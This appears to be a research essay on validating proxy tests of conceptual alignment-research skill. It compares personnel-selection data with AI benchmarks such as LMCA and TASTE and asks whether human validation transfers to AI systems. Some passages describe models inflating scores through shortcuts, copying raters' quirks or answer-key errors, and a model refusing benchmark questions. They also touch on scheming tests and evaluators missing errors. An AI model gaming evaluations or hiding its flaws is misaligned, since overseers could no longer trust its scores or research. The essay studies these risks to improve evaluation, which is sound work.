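Personnel psychologists have spent decades correlating tests with job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare their revised estimates with Schmidt and Hunter's widely used 1998 summary.

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Variance explained, revised | Standard deviation between settings |
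|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% | 0.19 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.13 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% | 0.09 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 | 10%, later 5% | 0.14 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% | 0.16 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.11 |

These figures allow for noise in the performance measure but not in the test, so the comparable value for the second invented sample is 0.50, which is higher than the average for any predictor in the table. A proxy with a true value that high would be an unusually good test, so if a small study reports such a value, chance or a shared outlook is a more likely explanation.

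Most of the revisions come from a dispute about range restriction. Earlier researchers used studies that followed applicants, where the narrowing can be large, to estimate how much hiring had narrowed the range of scores. They then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees, which make up about 80% of the total. Sackett and colleagues argue that the narrowing is usually slight in studies of existing employees, because those employees were hired on some basis other than the measure being studied. They recommend making no correction without a sound estimate of the narrowing.

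*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the reasons for not correcting studies of existing employees for range restriction. Other critics object that omitting this correction, or not allowing for job complexity, is a subjective decision that lowers the estimate for mental ability.

A study of working alignment researchers resembles a study of existing employees, and nobody knows how widely proxy scores vary among everyone who might enter the field. If the researchers have 90% of that spread, an observed correlation of 0.40 corrects to 0.44, and the proxy would explain 19% of the variance. If they have half of it, the correlation corrects to 0.66, and the proxy would explain 43%. The difference would come entirely from a guess about the spread. It seems right to follow Sackett and colleagues' rule here, and to show the two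 corrected values separately as a range of possibilities.

### Larger samples, stated priors and longer follow-up

Pooling data across institutions is the most direct way to get more people. If ten institutions each tested 24 people with the same items and contribution scale, the interval around a correlation of 0.40 could narrow to about 0.28–0.51, provided the true correlation is the same everywhere. The investigators should calculate the correlation within each institution and then average the results. Otherwise, one institution whose members score high on both measures could produce an overall correlation that doesn't exist within any institution. The spread between settings in the personnel data suggests that the true correlation will vary, which makes the pooled estimate less certain.

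Pooled across the three MATS cohorts that wrote research plans, the average correlation with mentors' ratings is 0.13 (interval about 0.00 to 0.25). MATS used different scoring rubrics in different cohorts, so the average assumes that the rubrics measured roughly the same thing.

A Bayesian analysis makes better use of a small sample by combining it with a prior, a stated range of values considered plausible before the study. The table shows the results of combining three different priors with the observed correlation of 0.40 in 24 people.

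| Prior | 95% range of the prior | Estimate after the study | 95% range after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no prior opinion | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.34 | −0.04 to 0.63 |
| Similar to work samples and job knowledge tests | 0.02 to 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| Similar to the MATS research plans | −0.19 to 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.42 |

After seeing the data, someone who expected the proxy to work like a good employment test would estimate that it explains 11% of the variance, and someone who expected it to work like the research plans would estimate 4%. Publishing both estimates shows readers how much of the conclusion comes from the 24 people and how much from the prior. The investigator has to choose the priors before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick the ones that give a favourable answer.

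Neither method shows whether good judgement leads to contribution or whether years of contributing teach people to do well on the proxy. To find out, an investigator can test novices before they enter the field and measure their contributions later. This also reduces the advantage of familiarity with the literature, since few novices will have read much of it.

The follow-up has to be long, and five years seems a reasonable minimum. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that 14% of fellows in the latest cohort had published something after about six months, compared with 62% of an earlier cohort after about two years. It can take even longer to tell whether a conceptual idea is valuable. Few novices will make a major contribution within five years, so even a study of 200 would mostly measure who does competent work.

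MATS receives about 2,200 applications for a cohort, so a fellowship of that size could test enough people. The investigator should follow everyone who takes the proxy, including those who are rejected or leave the field, since following only successful applicants would bring back range restriction. Mentors, employers and the people who later rate contributions should not see the scores. If a high score helped someone get a job, it would help produce the contribution it was supposed to predict.

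## Applying a result from human researchers to AI systems

Suppose strong researchers clearly outscore novices on a proxy, whichever school of thought wrote the answer key, and the scores also correlate with contribution. An AI system then scores as high as the strong researchers. Concluding that the system is as good as they are at conceptual alignment research requires an assumption that no study of people can test.

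### The inference step by step

1. Among people, higher scores go with more skill at conceptual alignment research.
2. A given score indicates as much skill in an AI system as it does in a person.
3. The system scores within the strong researchers' range.
4. The system therefore has about as much skill as they do.
5. It will use that skill when it does research, and not only when it takes the test.

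The human study provides evidence for step 1, and the developer can measure step 3. Step 2 is the assumption of measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. For every level of skill s, it requires that

expected score of a person with skill s = expected score of an AI system with skill s

In an invented example, people's average score is 50 + 5 × skill. Novices have a skill of 2 and average 60, and strong researchers have a skill of 6 and average 80. If invariance holds, a system that scores 75 has a skill of 5. But suppose AI systems gain 15 extra points because they have read the standard objections to well-known arguments. The formula for systems is then 65 + 5 × skill, and a system that scores 75 has a skill of 2, the same as a novice.

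How much damage this does depends on what the developer wants to compare.

| How AI systems differ from people | Comparing two systems | Comparing a system with people |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Sound | Sound |
| Every system gains the same extra points | Sound | Misleading |
| Some systems gain more extra points than others | Misleading | Misleading |
| Skill raises systems' scores, but by less than it raises people's | The order is right, but differences in skill look too small | Misleading |
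| Skill does not affect systems' scores | Meaningless | Meaningless |

When psychologists give a test to two groups of people, they can compare people with the same total score and look for items that are unusually hard for one group. This method needs large samples, and it can't detect an advantage that is equally large on every item.

### The case for relying on human results

The strongest argument for the inference is that the task requires the same judgements from humans and AI systems. In the LMCA example about Aunt Dahlia, a reader has to distinguish reporting somebody's belief about an obligation from stating an obligation. If a system gets hundreds of such items right, in unfamiliar wording and on unfamiliar topics, it is hard to deny that it can judge arguments, whatever method it uses.

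AI systems learn largely from human writing, and their abilities are related much as people's are. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 591 language models in which scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73.

Human results also matter because, without them, a developer could compare a proxy only with other benchmarks, few of which have been checked against anything better.

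If strong researchers do no better than novices on a proxy, there is little reason to expect it to distinguish good AI systems from bad ones. The main exception is a task on which people rarely fail, such as ACCoRD's consistency checks. These might not separate strong researchers from novices, but inconsistent answers would still be a reason to distrust an AI system.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much a human study can contribute. Suppose 40% of candidate proxies measure the skill in AI systems, and that these also measure it in people, with a true d of 1.0 between strong and novice researchers. Suppose also that 40% of the proxies that don't measure the skill in AI systems still pass the human study, perhaps because they reward familiarity with the field.

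| Study | Probability that the proxy works for AI systems if it passes | Probability if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people per group (65% power) | 52% | 28% |
| 24 people per group (92% power) | 61% | 8% |

The larger study is much better at ruling proxies out than at confirming them, because adding participants doesn't make useless proxies less likely to pass.

### Why the same score may mean less in an AI system

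Among people, a proxy such as rating arguments can predict research contribution without testing anything that produces it. If reasoning ability correlates at 0.6 with both the proxy and contribution, and nothing else connects them, the proxy and contribution will correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). This makes the proxy somewhat useful for selecting people, but training can make an AI system good at rating arguments without improving the other things that reasoning ability helps people do.

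Experience causes a similar problem. A person who judges arguments as well as a strong researcher has usually spent years writing, answering critics and abandoning bad ideas. An AI system might reach the same score and still be unable to keep a project on course for a month. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. Such a large gap between the two kinds of work is rare in people.

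Having seen the items before may also inflate a system's score. Epoch AI notes that the LMCA dataset is not public, which makes models less likely to have seen the ratings. But of the 442 positions in the 2025 release, 168 came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs or online forums. A model may have read many of these, along with published replies to them. Some strong researchers will have read many of them too, but none has read as widely as a model has.

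A model can also gain marks by recognising whether a human or an AI wrote a critique. AI models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 release, and these are disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well "in meaningless ways" by noticing such differences. Suppose AI critiques have an average rating of 0.2 and human ones 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. A model that could only tell the two groups apart would have a correlation of 0.37 with the ratings, or 37 points on LMCA's current scale. People can use the same clue, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that models can detect authorship from signs that a human reviewer would not think to check.

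A model can also learn the habits of individual raters. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the TASTE researchers' earlier ratings and asked them to briefly explain each predicted rating. The models often relied on simple rules about which techniques a researcher liked. In one explanation, a model described a researcher as someone who mostly gave 3s and saved 4s for certain kinds of project. This may help predict that researcher's scores, but it gives no information about whether the project is worth doing.

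Results from human researchers are even harder to apply to an AI system that has been trained on the proxy. Bowkis and colleagues describe a developer who wants a system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, and trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the system becomes good at predicting the results of flawed tests. Human participants practise for an hour at most, so their results can't show what a score means after a system has trained on thousands of similar items.

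### Flawed human judgement and unfamiliar errors

Bowkis and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed. They compare it to the nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Physicists widely accepted the aether without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Alignment researchers can't count on a similar correction, because a mistaken judgement that a system is safe could lead a developer to deploy it before anybody finds the mistake.

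If strong researchers share a mistaken view, the answer key will contain it. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 100 two-choice items. A system with perfect judgement would score 80, while a system that has learned to copy the researchers' answers, including their mistakes, would score 100. Training on human approval pushes systems towards copying, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice.

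AI systems may also make errors that people do not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, so a proxy built from arguments that people find difficult would probably not include anything like it.

Twelve strong researchers have different blind spots and criticise one another's work, whereas a thousand copies of one AI system share weights and training, so they are likely to miss the same things. A body of research by the system could therefore be less reliable than one by many people, even if the system has the same score and skill as the average strong researcher.

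The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) offers a partial reply. It argues that AI systems need only reach better conclusions than people otherwise would, not have perfect judgement, and that developers can train them to improve their beliefs in ways people can recognise. One commenter objects that the worrying kind of bad research is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work. The post's author replies that systems trained to look for subtle problems would find those too, provided people can identify such problems during training. Bowkis and colleagues, however, are concerned with problems that people cannot identify.

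Some AI errors are ones a hasty person could easily make. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave a strength of 0.9 to the critique that the first premise about Aunt Dahlia already contains an "ought". Cooper and colleagues, whose raters had given it between 0 and 0.1, describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached a conclusion without much thought.

Better tests can reduce the problems of exposure and style. They help less with shared errors in the answer key and with skills that go together in people but not in AI systems, so those two objections are more serious.

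### Scores on the index and on TASTE

On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score as of 10 August 2026, with 73.6 and a margin of error of 2.1. Random guessing would score 0, and Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 91. This follows from the weights and ceilings of the three components:

0.6 × 85 (LMCA) + 0.2 × 100 (ACCoRD) + 0.2 × 100 (DTBench) = 91

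DTBench now leaves little room for improvement. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answers 98% of its questions correctly, while guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. A model with full marks on DTBench and ACCoRD would still need 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6 overall. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start to saturate in about August 2027.

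Opus 5 did much worse on TASTE. In the standard version, a model predicts which of two proposals a particular researcher scored higher. Baig and colleagues average the model's answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions that show or hide the research question each proposal was written for. They tested 19 models, three of which are in the table. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

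| Version of TASTE | Pairs | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | Human researchers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92 | 60% | 59% | 51% | 77% |
| Model states its own preference | 92 | 60% | 60% | 62% | – |
| No scoring rubric | 92 | 46% | 58% | 46% | – |
| Rubric and examples of earlier ratings | 92 | 59% | 66% | 41% | – |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 62% | 52% | 56% | 70% |

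Fable 5 had the highest standard score and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest, at 41%. The 19 models' scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and scores from guessing on 92 independent pairs would have one of 5.2. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would on average have scored about 60% and the worst about 40%. The standard scores therefore give almost no evidence that one model is better at this task than another.

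Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not simply guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues allowed it more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But both results come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent.

Fable 5's scores on both tests also partly include other models' answers, because it refused to answer some questions. On the index, Opus 5's answers replaced the missing ones. On TASTE, the replacements were Fable 5's own answers from another setting or answers from Claude Opus 4.8. Human participants rarely refuse to read an argument, so a human study is no guide to scoring refusals.

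### What the mismatch could mean

Opus 5's score of 73.6 out of a possible 91 looks like strong conceptual reasoning, but its 51% on TASTE looks like no research judgement. The simplest explanation is that TASTE is too small to measure the model's judgement. The 51% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 41% and 61%, and the model scored 62% when asked for its own preference. That 62% shouldn't replace the standard result, because choosing the best of several versions would exaggerate the model's accuracy. TASTE would need about 190 independent pairs to have 80% power to distinguish a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

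The tasks also differ in content, since TASTE is about experiments and LMCA is about arguments. A person or a model could be good at one and poor at the other, as Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise would suggest.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also put models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped select the best from a much larger number. This probably removed many with faults that AI models can easily detect, so the remaining differences would mostly be ones that models miss but human researchers could still see. This is range restriction that affects models more than people. Opus 4.6 itself scored 45% on the final pairs.

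Models may also notice the right features but give them the wrong weight. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgements of novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little correlation with the models' own choices (−0.22 to 0.12). The models mostly chose the proposal they considered more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but their judgements of importance correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). This could reflect poor judgement by the models or a disagreement about priorities with the three researchers who supplied most of the answer key.

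Finally, the index may reward a skill that doesn't help much with choosing research. This explanation would matter most to a developer, but the present results aren't enough to distinguish it from the others. It would be wrong to reject the index because of TASTE or to treat 73.6 as a measure of how close Opus 5 is to a strong researcher.

### Effects of order and of the research question

Two of TASTE's results show how an item can test something different in a model than in a person. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave each one changed by an average of 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since repeating a question in the same order changed it by 3 to 19 points. For Fable 5, both figures were 4, so order made no visible difference. For Qwen3.7-Max, the change was 25 points after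 a swap and 16 after a repeat.

Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46 across 19 models, only just statistically significant). Order also affected the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, but the effect is easier to correct in a model, because a developer can ask each question in both orders and average the answers, while a person would remember the first attempt.

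The research question had a larger effect. Under TASTE's rubric, people should not focus on how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. The models had the same rubric but often focused on this anyway, especially when both proposals were for the same question.

| Pairs | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | Human researchers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, shown to the model (74 pairs) | 69% | 66% | 52% | 76% |
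| Same question, shown to the model (18 pairs) | 31% | 33% | 22% | 82% |
| Same question, hidden from the model (18 pairs) | 47% | 53% | 39% | – |

When Opus 5 could see the question, it matched the answer key on only four of the 18 pairs of proposals for the same question. Random guessing would score four or lower less than 2% of the time, although Opus 5 was one of the worst of the 19 models on these pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. Judging by the models' written explanations, how well a proposal fit the question drove 42% of the choices between proposals for the same question and 5% of the other choices. Fable 5, one of the models under test, classified the explanations, so these percentages depend partly on its judgement.

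With only 18 pairs, the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect is real, these items measure research judgement in people but a habit of rewarding direct answers in models. A developer who saw only the total score would not know that invariance had failed.

### Comparing benchmarks with each other

Some researchers test whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure by comparing how they rank AI models. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that this was often not true for capabilities. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, produced more similar rankings than benchmarks of the same ability. One widely used social bias benchmark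 ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

Similar model rankings on LMCA and a new proxy are weak evidence that both measure conceptual skill. The rankings may be similar because both tests reflect general ability, or because both have models rate short texts. A developer should also test the models on a conceptual task in a different format and on an unrelated task such as coding, then check that the proxy agrees more closely with the conceptual task than with the unrelated one.

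Zhu applied two tests of validity to the same data and got different answers. The data covered the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular setting) on 12 benchmarks, four of which were meant to represent paid professional work or similar tasks. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu withheld one work benchmark and predicted its scores from the other 11, three factors did slightly better than one with the linear methods that predicted best, and worse than one with methods based on decision trees.

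A conceptual proxy could look valid just because newer models score higher on almost everything. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that LMCA scores closely tracked models' general capabilities. To check whether a proxy adds anything, a developer can predict its scores from a general capability index and release date, then test whether the differences between actual and predicted scores predict results on another conceptual task.

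TASTE scores do not rise with release date. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5 did nine months later. However, the scores vary no more than they would if the models were guessing, so they can't correlate reliably with anything. The lack of a trend is therefore little evidence that TASTE measures something other than general ability.

Both studies compare only AI models, so they can show that a proxy measures nothing distinctive in models, but not that it measures the same thing in models as in people.

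### Checks a developer could add

A developer should keep at least one proxy that nobody uses to train systems or choose between them. It should have a different format from the original proxy, have an answer key written by different people, and also be tested on strong and novice researchers. If training raises a system's score by 15 points on the original proxy but by only 2 points on the held-out proxy, most of the improvement is probably specific to the original.

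*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes a more ambitious version, in which developers withhold alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it AI agents can discover. A commenter on the post objects that the system must not be able to tell original research from work that people already know how to evaluate. The commenter argues that restricting the system's knowledge enough to ensure this might cripple it, and that the restricted system would differ from the one the developer plans to use.

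Comparing errors item by item takes less work. Suppose strong researchers usually fail 15 of 60 items, and a system also fails 15. If the errors are unrelated, the two sets should share about four items (15 × 15 ÷ 60).

| Items that both fail | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | The system finds different things difficult | Have people examine the items that only the system fails, and write more like them |
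| About 12 | The system and the researchers find the same things difficult, or the key is wrong on those items | Have another school of thought judge those items |

An overlap of 12 would support invariance if the key is right. An overlap of 4 would mean that the system and a strong researcher have different weaknesses despite their equal totals, so the developer should not treat them as interchangeable.

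TASTE allows a rough comparison of this kind. Fable 5 matched the key on 64% of the 63 pairs where the researchers in the other discussion pair supported the key, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where they opposed it. If Fable 5 made the same judgements as those researchers, the difference would be far larger. But with only 16 contested pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 points, so this is weak evidence. Developers should also test each item with the order changed, the wording changed and irrelevant context removed. If one of these changes affects AI systems much more than people, the original item was probably not measuring the same thing in both.

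The most direct check is to have the system do real research. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two of 40 proposals written by an AI system and entered them in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship, without telling the people choosing between proposals. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that they were AI-written. Two proposals are far too few to judge a system, and the result also depended on which two Baig and colleagues picked. They think AI proposals can seem comparable to human ones partly because the reviews are quick, with researchers spending 30 minutes at most.

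A better trial would give the same open questions to an AI system and to several strong researchers. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each answer would judge the answers immediately, and again two or three years later, after others had tried to build on them. The delay matters because first impressions may favour AI work. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ratings of AI ideas fell about three times as far as those of human ideas after researchers carried them out. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a faster alternative, in which a system continues a completed project from its notes and code, and evaluators compare its work with what people did.

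The trial should also measure how well the reviewers find errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, they would miss about 40% of similar errors in the system's real work, even when they review it favourably. The share they miss could be higher, because errors left over after training on human approval may be harder to find than planted ones.
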